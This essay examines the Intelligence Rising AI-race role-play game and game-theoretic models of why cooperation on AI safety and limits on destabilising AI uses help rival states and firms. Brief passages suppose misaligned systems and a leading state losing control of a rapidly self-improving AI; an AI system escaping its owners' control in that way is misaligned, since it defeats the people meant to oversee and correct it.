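# Cooperation on AI Safety and Restraint on Destabilising Uses: Why They Help and What Makes Them Last in Strategic Simulations

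## The role-play game behind the finding

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Players act as governments and technology companies, mostly American and Chinese, over a decade or so of an AI race, in which companies or states try to reach more advanced AI before their rivals. Researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game to train people who may one day face the decisions it simulates, and to explore where those decisions might lead.

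An early result, reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), is that two kinds of behaviour "seem to both be robustly beneficial" in the game and are often necessary for all players to reach a good outcome. One is cooperation on AI safety, which can mean sharing safety research, agreeing on safety rules, or jointly slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The other is some restriction on destabilising uses of AI, which make conflict or social breakdown more likely, such as autonomous weapons or cyberweapons.

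They wrote that agreements of this sort come more easily if players already lean towards pro-social strategies, if cooperation starts early and players then maintain and expand it, or if players recognise a common threat. Their examples of a threat are an unsafe or destabilising technology nearing completion and the aftermath of a major accident. Any one of the three conditions may help without the others.

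Once a common threat emerges and the need for cooperation becomes clear, players can also sometimes excuse their rivals' earlier behaviour, from tariffs and poaching staff to espionage and sabotage.

The finding is the impression of three people who had watched the games closely, and it is itself hedged with "seem", "some", "often" and "sometimes". Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants each, but most of these were free-form games in which they found patterns hard to identify. The patterns they reported came from a newer, more structured version, which they said had been played only a small number of times. They did not report how many games included an agreement, or how those games ended compared with the rest.

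The same list includes two other relevant patterns. In almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. Yet coalitions between governments, between companies, and even between the heads of rival AI laboratories could be stable.

### From free play to written rules

The game goes back to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Three people took part, and it "did not end well", according to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*. Avin's survey of ways to study the future of AI, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, singled out scenario role-plays as an important method, which led directly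 to the game.

For about two years the designers ran the game as free play. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and whether an attempt worked depended heavily on how the facilitator understood the world. In one game, three players governed the United States, China and the European Union until 2035. By then unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income kept most people content, and someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sources put the chance that it was safe at anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Games like this produce rich scenarios but are hard to compare with one another.

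In late summer 2019, the team spent five days in Oxford building a structured version of the game. The date comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). Avin and colleagues published their finding in February 2020, so the structured games behind it must have been played in the few months before that.

A second workshop that February, and then the pandemic, changed the game again. The team began testing an online version in April 2020 and resumed in-person games in 2022, when it also set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run the project. The charity has since worked on other simulations too. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) lists it among the presenters of Science 2030, a role-play about AI in scientific research.

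### How a game runs

The usual game has four teams: the American and Chinese governments, and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet or Microsoft for the US and Tencent or Baidu for China. Most teams have two or three people. In the free-play years the designers tried many other roles, but actors who could neither develop advanced AI nor govern it directly had little to do and tended not to change the outcome much. A facilitator, who belongs to no team, narrates events and decides the result of each move.

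Every team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. Each round represents two years. The players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow about half an hour per round and four to six rounds per game. Gruetzemacher told Axios, for *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that a shorter version "just doesn't work", although an abridged game of about three hours exists.

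Each round opens with negotiation, when teams can promise each other anything, publicly or privately. Each team then commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all of them together. An action can be almost anything the team can describe, such as a treaty, a recruitment drive, a blockade or a hack. One must be public, and the other may be secret. The limit of two matters because a round represents two years, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on its navy has none left for AI policy during that time.

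Research is handled separately. Each round, every team with AI researchers, which the game calls "talent", must assign all of them, openly or in secret, to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. The current tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling of the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at each level unlocks products and capabilities that benefit the team. On the briefing slides, a general language model gives its owner one more unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. A destabilising use can therefore be a good move for the team that makes it. Many advances also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that remain until someone uses an action to address them. Safety research is on the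 same tree, so talent assigned to it is unavailable for other projects.

The fourth and last level is radically transformative AI, the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or industry did. Its two forms are AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, and comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of more specialised systems.

In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. According to the briefing slides, a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success, so each die succeeds one time in three, and the chance of at least one success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. This chance is 33 per cent with one die, 70 per cent with three and 87 per cent with five. Each extra unit of talent raises it by less than the one before.

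All teams share a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower it, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it falling to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The 2020 version used an inverted score called "world chaos". A team wins if one of its powers, or its budget, stays 3 points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if stability reaches 0, or if anyone develops transformative AI with insufficient safety measures.

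That last condition depends on a safety check, a final roll made when a team deploys its system. Facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged a system's safety. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one bad result spoils the ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the chance that three are all safe is about 51 per cent. Even players who agreed to go slowly and kept their word typically still have to roll.

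The designers wrote down these conditions for winning and losing only after the 2020 version, so Avin and colleagues had no formal threshold in mind when they spoke of a good outcome. After each free-form game, players discussed how well they had done by the standards of their own roles, and the facilitators formed a view of the resulting world.

### An invented turn

Suppose it is the third round. Stability is at 6, Alphabet leads in the language lane, and disinformation from an automated propaganda tool is still an open concern.

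In the negotiation, the American team proposes a joint safety institute. Both companies would put part of their talent into safety research and publish the results. The Chinese team agrees on the condition that the American team drops its plan for an autonomous cyber weapon. The American team drops it, and neither side brings up espionage.

The teams separate and write down their moves. The United States uses its public action to found the institute and its secret one to harden the government's networks. China publicly joins the institute and secretly orders a cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet has five units of talent, and the facilitator has said that one success will be enough to reach the next language level. Without the agreement, Alphabet would have put all five units into language, for an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Under the agreement, it puts three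 into safety, for a 70 per cent chance, and two into language, for a 56 per cent chance. Tencent also splits its smaller staff between safety and language, and rolls no success on either.

Alphabet's safety dice show 2, 5 and 6, and the project succeeds. The language dice show 1 and 4, and that project fails. China's hackers also get through, but the facilitator tells only the Chinese team. The public news covers a new institute and a useful safety result. No team used an action on disinformation, so stability falls to 5.

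Cooperating lowered Alphabet's chance of advancing by 31 percentage points and produced a safety result that all four teams can use. The Americans go into the next negotiation believing that the arrangement works. They are right about safety, but they don't know that their partner now has Alphabet's research.

### What 43 later games added

The 2020 finding rested on a handful of structured games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their evidence is what the three facilitators (Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher) remembered, helped by written forms for 17 of the games. Each facilitator listed his own observations before the three sorted the lists together in a session led by a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games. The facilitators had also designed the game, and their players came mostly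 from circles already interested in AI risk.

The later article is, if anything, firmer than the earlier one about the value of cooperation. It says good futures "almost always require coordination" between actors whose incentives push them to compete. The 2020 paper listed circumstances in which agreements are easier to establish, but by 2025 the facilitators were calling cooperation "a major challenge" and reporting that it usually came about only through intervention from above, as when a state nationalised its AI company or formed a partnership with it. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and defections from those agreements were common.

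The two papers are consistent because something can be both necessary and hard to get, as in many games about conflict.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, typically describes this difficulty using the idea of an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Players can therefore have no reason to move first even when the result may be bad.

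Two sides in an AI race, A and B, can each cooperate by keeping to shared safety rules, or defect by taking advantage of the other's restraint and pushing ahead. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side can gain by switching alone. Both sides get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

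The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag if they all hold their positions, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Turning the table into a stag hunt requires only lowering a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better to cooperate if B cooperates (3 against 2) and to defect if B defects (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one where both cooperate and get 3 each, and one where both defect and get 1 each. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* to A on average, and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more likely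 than not to cooperate (*p* > 1/2).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 4*p* + 1 for defecting and 3*p* for cooperating, so defecting is better at any value of *p*. Even if A trusted B completely, A would still do better by defecting, at least if they play only once. Reassurance can therefore be enough to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings.

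Intelligence Rising has elements of both. A team wins alone if it gets 3 points ahead of the rest or deploys a safe system before anyone else, and these prizes resemble the 5 for defecting alone. But if the system is unsafe or stability collapses, the team that defected loses along with everyone else. The more likely that ending is, the less defecting alone is worth. If its value falls below the 3 for mutual cooperation and the other payoffs stay the same, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

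Intelligence Rising is not strictly zero-sum, because its rules allow all the teams to lose together. In a strictly zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no agreement can leave both better off. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum", and players may well behave as if it were strictly so in the endgame, the last turns when transformative AI is close.

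Some facilitators present the choice to players in nearly the same form as these tables. After the teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator privately asks each team whether it complies or tries to defect. How easy it is to defect depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying that everyone is doing what they promised.

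## Why cooperation on safety can pay every side

If one company or state loses control of a very powerful AI system, its rivals are likely to suffer too. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful, and may gain by helping them to be.

In the last turn of Intelligence Rising, one failed safety roll gives every team a bad ending. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than one team often reaches transformative AI on that turn. If two independent systems are each 80 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that both are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. A team that perfects its own system can raise this to at most 80 per cent, because the remaining risk comes from its rival's system.

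If either system improves from 80 to 90 per cent, the joint chance rises to 72 per cent, so a team gains as much from its rival's improvement as from its own. If both improve to 90 per cent, the joint chance is 81 per cent. A team that makes such an advance and keeps it secret therefore gives up nine percentage points of its own chance of a good ending.

### Paying for safety that others use

Safety research that everyone can use is a common good, and common goods invite free-riding. A team that contributes nothing still benefits.

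Suppose a good ending is worth 100 points to each of two teams and requires both their AI systems to be safe. A shared project would raise each system's chance of being safe from 80 to 90 per cent. The chance that both are safe would rise by 17 percentage points, so the project is worth 17 points to each team. If it requires 10 points, either team gains by contributing them all, even if the other contributes nothing. If it requires 25, neither team will contribute the full amount alone, although the project is worth 34 points to the two together. An agreement to contribute equally would leave each team 4.5 points better off.

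The game's facilitators came to a similar view. They no longer expect companies and states to contribute equally to safety research, but they think some should support the "safety commons" even if others benefit without contributing. In their games, some teams entered the endgame far behind others on safety. A team might have kept its safety research private because publishing would reveal something about its capabilities. Another might have lacked the people to apply published work, or the time to adapt it to a system it was not designed for. A result shared on the last turn may therefore come too late to help.

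Companies close to transformative AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Some players paused earlier, before anyone had reached the last level of the technology tree. The facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe, but add that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

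### The first model of the race

Formal work on the problem began with *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*.

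A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also makes its own victory more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Increasing the number of teams to five raises that chance to 80 per cent, while keeping two teams and halving the enmity reduces it to zero.

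In the 50 per cent case, both teams have cut corners by the same amount, so each has a one in two chance of winning. The winner's system has a one in two chance of being safe, which gives each team an expected value of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would be just as likely to win, but the winner's system would be safe, so the expected value would be 0.5. An agreement that both teams kept would therefore double what each can expect.

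Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If the same two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who can see a close rival takes more risks.

In the model, teams choose only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint, and a disaster is never worse than total defeat by a hated rival. Many people would think extinction much worse than such a defeat.

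### When two firms would rather slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI capabilities no faster than safety advances. Other heads of AI companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them.

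The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was in front. Because the danger depends on where the frontier is, firms that pause above the threshold stay at risk until safety catches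 up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits of exp(*αA* − *βB*) at each moment. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

This example uses an own-capability gain of 0.3, a rival effect of 0.2, a discount rate of 0.15 and a safety speed of 0.5. Time is measured in years, and the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly at the threshold.

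If both pace, they advance at speed 0.5. Their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 5 per cent a year, and no disaster can happen. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profits. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster happens, and future profits are worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times current annual profits. Pacing therefore pays both firms more if the hazard *λ* exceeds 0.05.

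Two firms can both prefer pacing and still end up racing, as in the stag hunt, so comparing payoffs is not enough to predict what they will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria that hold at every point in the game, and find two cut-offs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which here are 0.05 and 0.15. Below the lower cut-off, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between them, both are. Above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

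| Hazard rate | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of mutual racing | Value of mutual pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 63% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 86% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing only |

If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the same cut-offs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the varying hazard.

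A firm that paces for two years ends up one unit of capability behind where racing would have put it, which lowers its profit by 0.3 on the profit formula's logarithmic scale. If its rival also paces, the firm regains 0.2 because the rival is weaker too, leaving a net loss of 0.1. Both firms avoid two years of hazard, so the cut-off above which pacing together is worthwhile is a hazard of 0.05 a year. A firm that paces alone loses the full 0.3, which raises the cut-off to 0.15. Even then, pacing alone reduces the danger only if the firm is ahead, because otherwise its rival keeps pushing the frontier forward.

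An agreement can therefore help most in the middle region. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows against a rival that always races gets only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows in this way gets 0.3396 times its initial annual profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately, and that difference is enough to keep the race going.

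Pacing also works only if safety can catch up soon enough. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may extend its lead for a while before it waits. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety reaches them if they are slightly above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. At a hazard of 0.10 in the example, a joint pause is worthwhile only if the frontier is less than about 1.6 units above the threshold, a gap that safety takes just over three years to close.

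Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the safety speed rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs in the example fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 leaves only pacing. The model treats this speed as fixed, but if shared research raised it in the real world, sharing research would also help sustain pacing, because the companies involved would have less to gain from racing.

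The firms will tolerate a striking amount of danger. At a hazard just under 0.15, racing is still an equilibrium, even though it carries a chance of disaster of about 78 per cent within ten years, because each firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to persuade to pace if they took some account of the harm to everyone else.

The arrangement that is best for the firms is not always the safest. For hazards between 0.05 and 0.15 in the example, there is another equilibrium in which the firms cooperate by taking long turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

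All of these results assume that each firm can see promptly what the other is doing, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Four worlds for two states

For a state, disaster or defeat could mean much more than lost profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, or pause its development. In the model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and its system will then be safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

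A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the other side, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), defeat is worth 0, so when *C* = 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the requirements for building superintelligence are.

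These quantities place any pair of states in one of four "worlds":

- In **Preemption**, the only stable outcome is that both race, even if both expect it to end badly.
- In **Trust**, the states face a stag hunt. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and both states prefer the pause.
- In **Safe Harmony**, the only stable outcome is that both pause.
- In **Subversion**, the state in front pauses and the one behind races, hoping to overtake it.

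The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much the boundaries can move. For two equally capable states, they give these ranges for the cost of catastrophe *C*:

| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

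A pair of states can therefore move away from Preemption if they come to see a catastrophe as more harmful, if the winner's advantage shrinks, or if they become less sure that a sprint would succeed. States are more tempted to race when they know what superintelligence requires, because cutting corners then gives a more reliable advantage.

A gap in capability can leave only the leading state taking precautions. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty. For values of *C* between about 0.3 and 1.8, the pair is in Subversion. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the other state's best chance of winning is to skip precautions. Above 1.8, both pause. A responsible leader is therefore not enough to ensure that both states take care, at least if the state behind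 it sees a catastrophe as bearable.

Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that governments would give up a lead, since a government can fund a safety institute and race at the same time. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it will be safe. Even so, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

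### The case for racing

The 2020 paper on Intelligence Rising called cooperation on safety "robustly" beneficial, which suggests that it helps under a wide range of conditions. Other models of the AI race give reason to doubt this.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, starts by modelling the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps rivals cooperate.

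But Root's last version adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous technology. These could create conditions for cooperation. So Root and Roussel disagree less than it first appears. The two powers sabotage each other when the payoffs don't include a shared disaster, but cooperation becomes possible once that disaster is included and is large enough.

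Many people who favour racing accept that AI might cause a disaster but think losing to a rival would be worse than the added risk, especially if the winner could dominate everyone else for good. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, a state that sees total defeat as equal to catastrophe has *W* = 1 and *C* = 0. Two equal states with this view are in Preemption at both levels of uncertainty in the table above. Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

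Tan (2025) makes the most direct challenge to the shared-disaster argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the size of a shared disaster may not deter anyone. If a rival is about to deploy a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a state that waits faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance of defeat. If the state deploys a similar system first, it faces the same chance of catastrophe but an 80 per cent chance of victory. Because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, its severity does not affect the choice. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which it is rational to deploy even though the expected result is a loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

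The argument is valid, but it depends on the risk being the same whatever the state does. In Intelligence Rising, each additional system adds to the risk because it brings another roll. If the rival is certain to deploy a system that is 80 per cent safe, a team that holds back faces a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and a team that deploys a similar system faces 36 per cent. Suppose that deploying successfully alongside the rival is worth 1, being left behind is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Then deploying is worth 0.64 − 0.36*C* and holding back is worth −0.20*C*, so the team should hold back if *C* is more than 4. If being left behind is worth 0.5, it should hold back if *C* is more than 1.5.

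How bad it is to lose the race therefore matters as much as how bad the disaster is. Tan assumes that the state that finishes second receives almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind keeps earning and can catch up. This helps explain why greater danger leads to restraint in their model but not in Tan's. Tan also studies a race that is already under way, and contrasts it with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to start one. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first.

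Tan's remedies follow from the same logic. Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, so that whoever deploys an unsafe system loses more than its rivals do. Tan also suggests sharing the prize, which gives everyone less reason to rush. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising reached a similar conclusion from watching players. States that were about to lose often attacked because they feared living under a rival's system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now think the best outcomes often require an agreement that each side will keep its autonomy and values, whoever develops transformative AI first.

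### The reply to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant the advocates of racing most of their assumptions and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
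| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After questioning the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Several largely independent dangers lower the value of a mutual race, and technical safety research addresses only some of them. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, an owner could use one to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could also pile up until society broke down, or people could gradually hand over control to machines because everyone else was doing so.

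Several risks lower the value of racing alone. A state may need a very large lead to dominate everyone else, and such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. If AI suddenly begins to improve itself very quickly, the leading state may also lose control of its own systems, which would leave it with no advantage.

The last step raises the value of mutual restraint, since countries that cooperate can also develop safety techniques together, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. This makes the game a stag hunt. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is a greater than one-third chance that its rival will do the same, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the ranking of the outcomes seriously.

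The argument depends mostly on its last step. After the first step, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and after the second, racing alone is only as good as mutual restraint. The last step turns the game into a stag hunt by claiming that countries could cooperate well enough to gain something extra. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is, though they point out that rivals managed substantial cooperation during the Cold War. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, based on the fact that one country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for another. This is a good point about trade, but it does little to reassure a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive military lead.

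In every row of the table, racing is also better than holding back if the other side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In July 2025, they thought a true race between states had not yet begun, because governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries.

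Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. In Root's model the two sides end up resorting to sabotage, whereas here the threat of it is meant to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this system might gain time, but they warn that sabotage could escalate into war and that deterrence would weaken as developers learned to do without large data centres. Cooperation is the only option they call "robustly promising".

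### How robust the benefit is

Part of the disagreement is about whether slowing down makes AI any safer. Those who favour racing argue that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing down AI also slows down safety. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety advances at the same speed even while both firms pause. If safety stopped advancing whenever the firms paused, a pause above the threshold would never remove the danger.

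Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid development has drawbacks even if safety research depends on advanced systems. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level before the next ones replace them. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI can speed them up only so much. This is a good argument for pacing development, but it does not show that a long moratorium would be better still.

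Some forms of cooperation on safety are more robust than others. Slowing down together is worthwhile only if the danger is large enough, defeat is bearable, the other side is likely to reciprocate, and safety can catch up in the meantime. Sharing safety research requires much less. It improves everyone's odds on the final roll and can be worth the effort even if a rival contributes nothing.

Shared research can also weaken restraint. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose a new technique cuts the hazard of running ahead of the safety threshold from 0.10 to 0.04. Racing is then worth 11.1 to each firm, while pacing is still worth 10, so two firms that had been pacing would start to race. Their chance of a disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 33 per cent. Research that raises the threshold faster makes pacing more attractive instead. Companies that share a technique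 that lowers the hazard may therefore also need an agreement on speed.

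## Why limits on destabilising uses help, and which uses matter most

Safety research does little to stop a rival from starting a war out of fear of how an AI system's owner might use it. Reducing that danger requires some limit on which AI systems states and companies build or how they use them.

### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this dilemma can push even peaceful states into conflict. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few such precautions. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so Germany had reason to fear them. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that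 such a fleet could only be for attack.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race tends to settle down. A smaller build-up is not enough when attack is easier, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first.

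Fear of being attacked can give a state a strong reason to strike first, even if it prefers peace. In an invented example, peace is worth 10 to each of two states, striking first is worth 6, and being struck first is worth 0. Either state does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to attack. If limits on weapons suited to surprise attack raised the value of being struck first from 0 to 5, a state would hold off unless it thought an attack was more than 80 per cent likely. Such limits can therefore prevent a war between states that still distrust each other.

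Secrecy tends to make each side think an attack is more likely. A state that cannot see what its rival is building has to guess, and if a first strike could decide the war, waiting for clear evidence is too risky.

States can also misjudge whether weapons favour the attacker or the defender. In 1914, European armies believed that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Their navies already knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender at sea, and they began the war by preparing to defend themselves.

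In the Perry World House collection on the race to AGI, Sarah Kreps argues for faster development because she sees danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about their rivals' capabilities. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

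### How stability fell in the games

In Intelligence Rising, the shared stability score could fall a long way without a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it dropping from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, a loss of at least one point a turn. At that pace, a six-round game would end at or near 0, where everyone loses.

Part of this decline comes from the rules. The designers wanted companies to race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and this usually happened. But the players chose how to respond, and some government teams were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons when companies were already close to transformative AI. A team has only two policy actions per turn, so a campaign against one destabilising use can leave it with no time to address a worse one.

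Autonomous weapons often caused tension between the American government, which wanted them, and American companies, which had the researchers to build them. Companies sometimes refused, but in quite a few games they agreed to do the work in exchange for resources or favourable policy, and they often did it in secret. A company's refusal is therefore a weak restraint if its government can offer something the company wants more.

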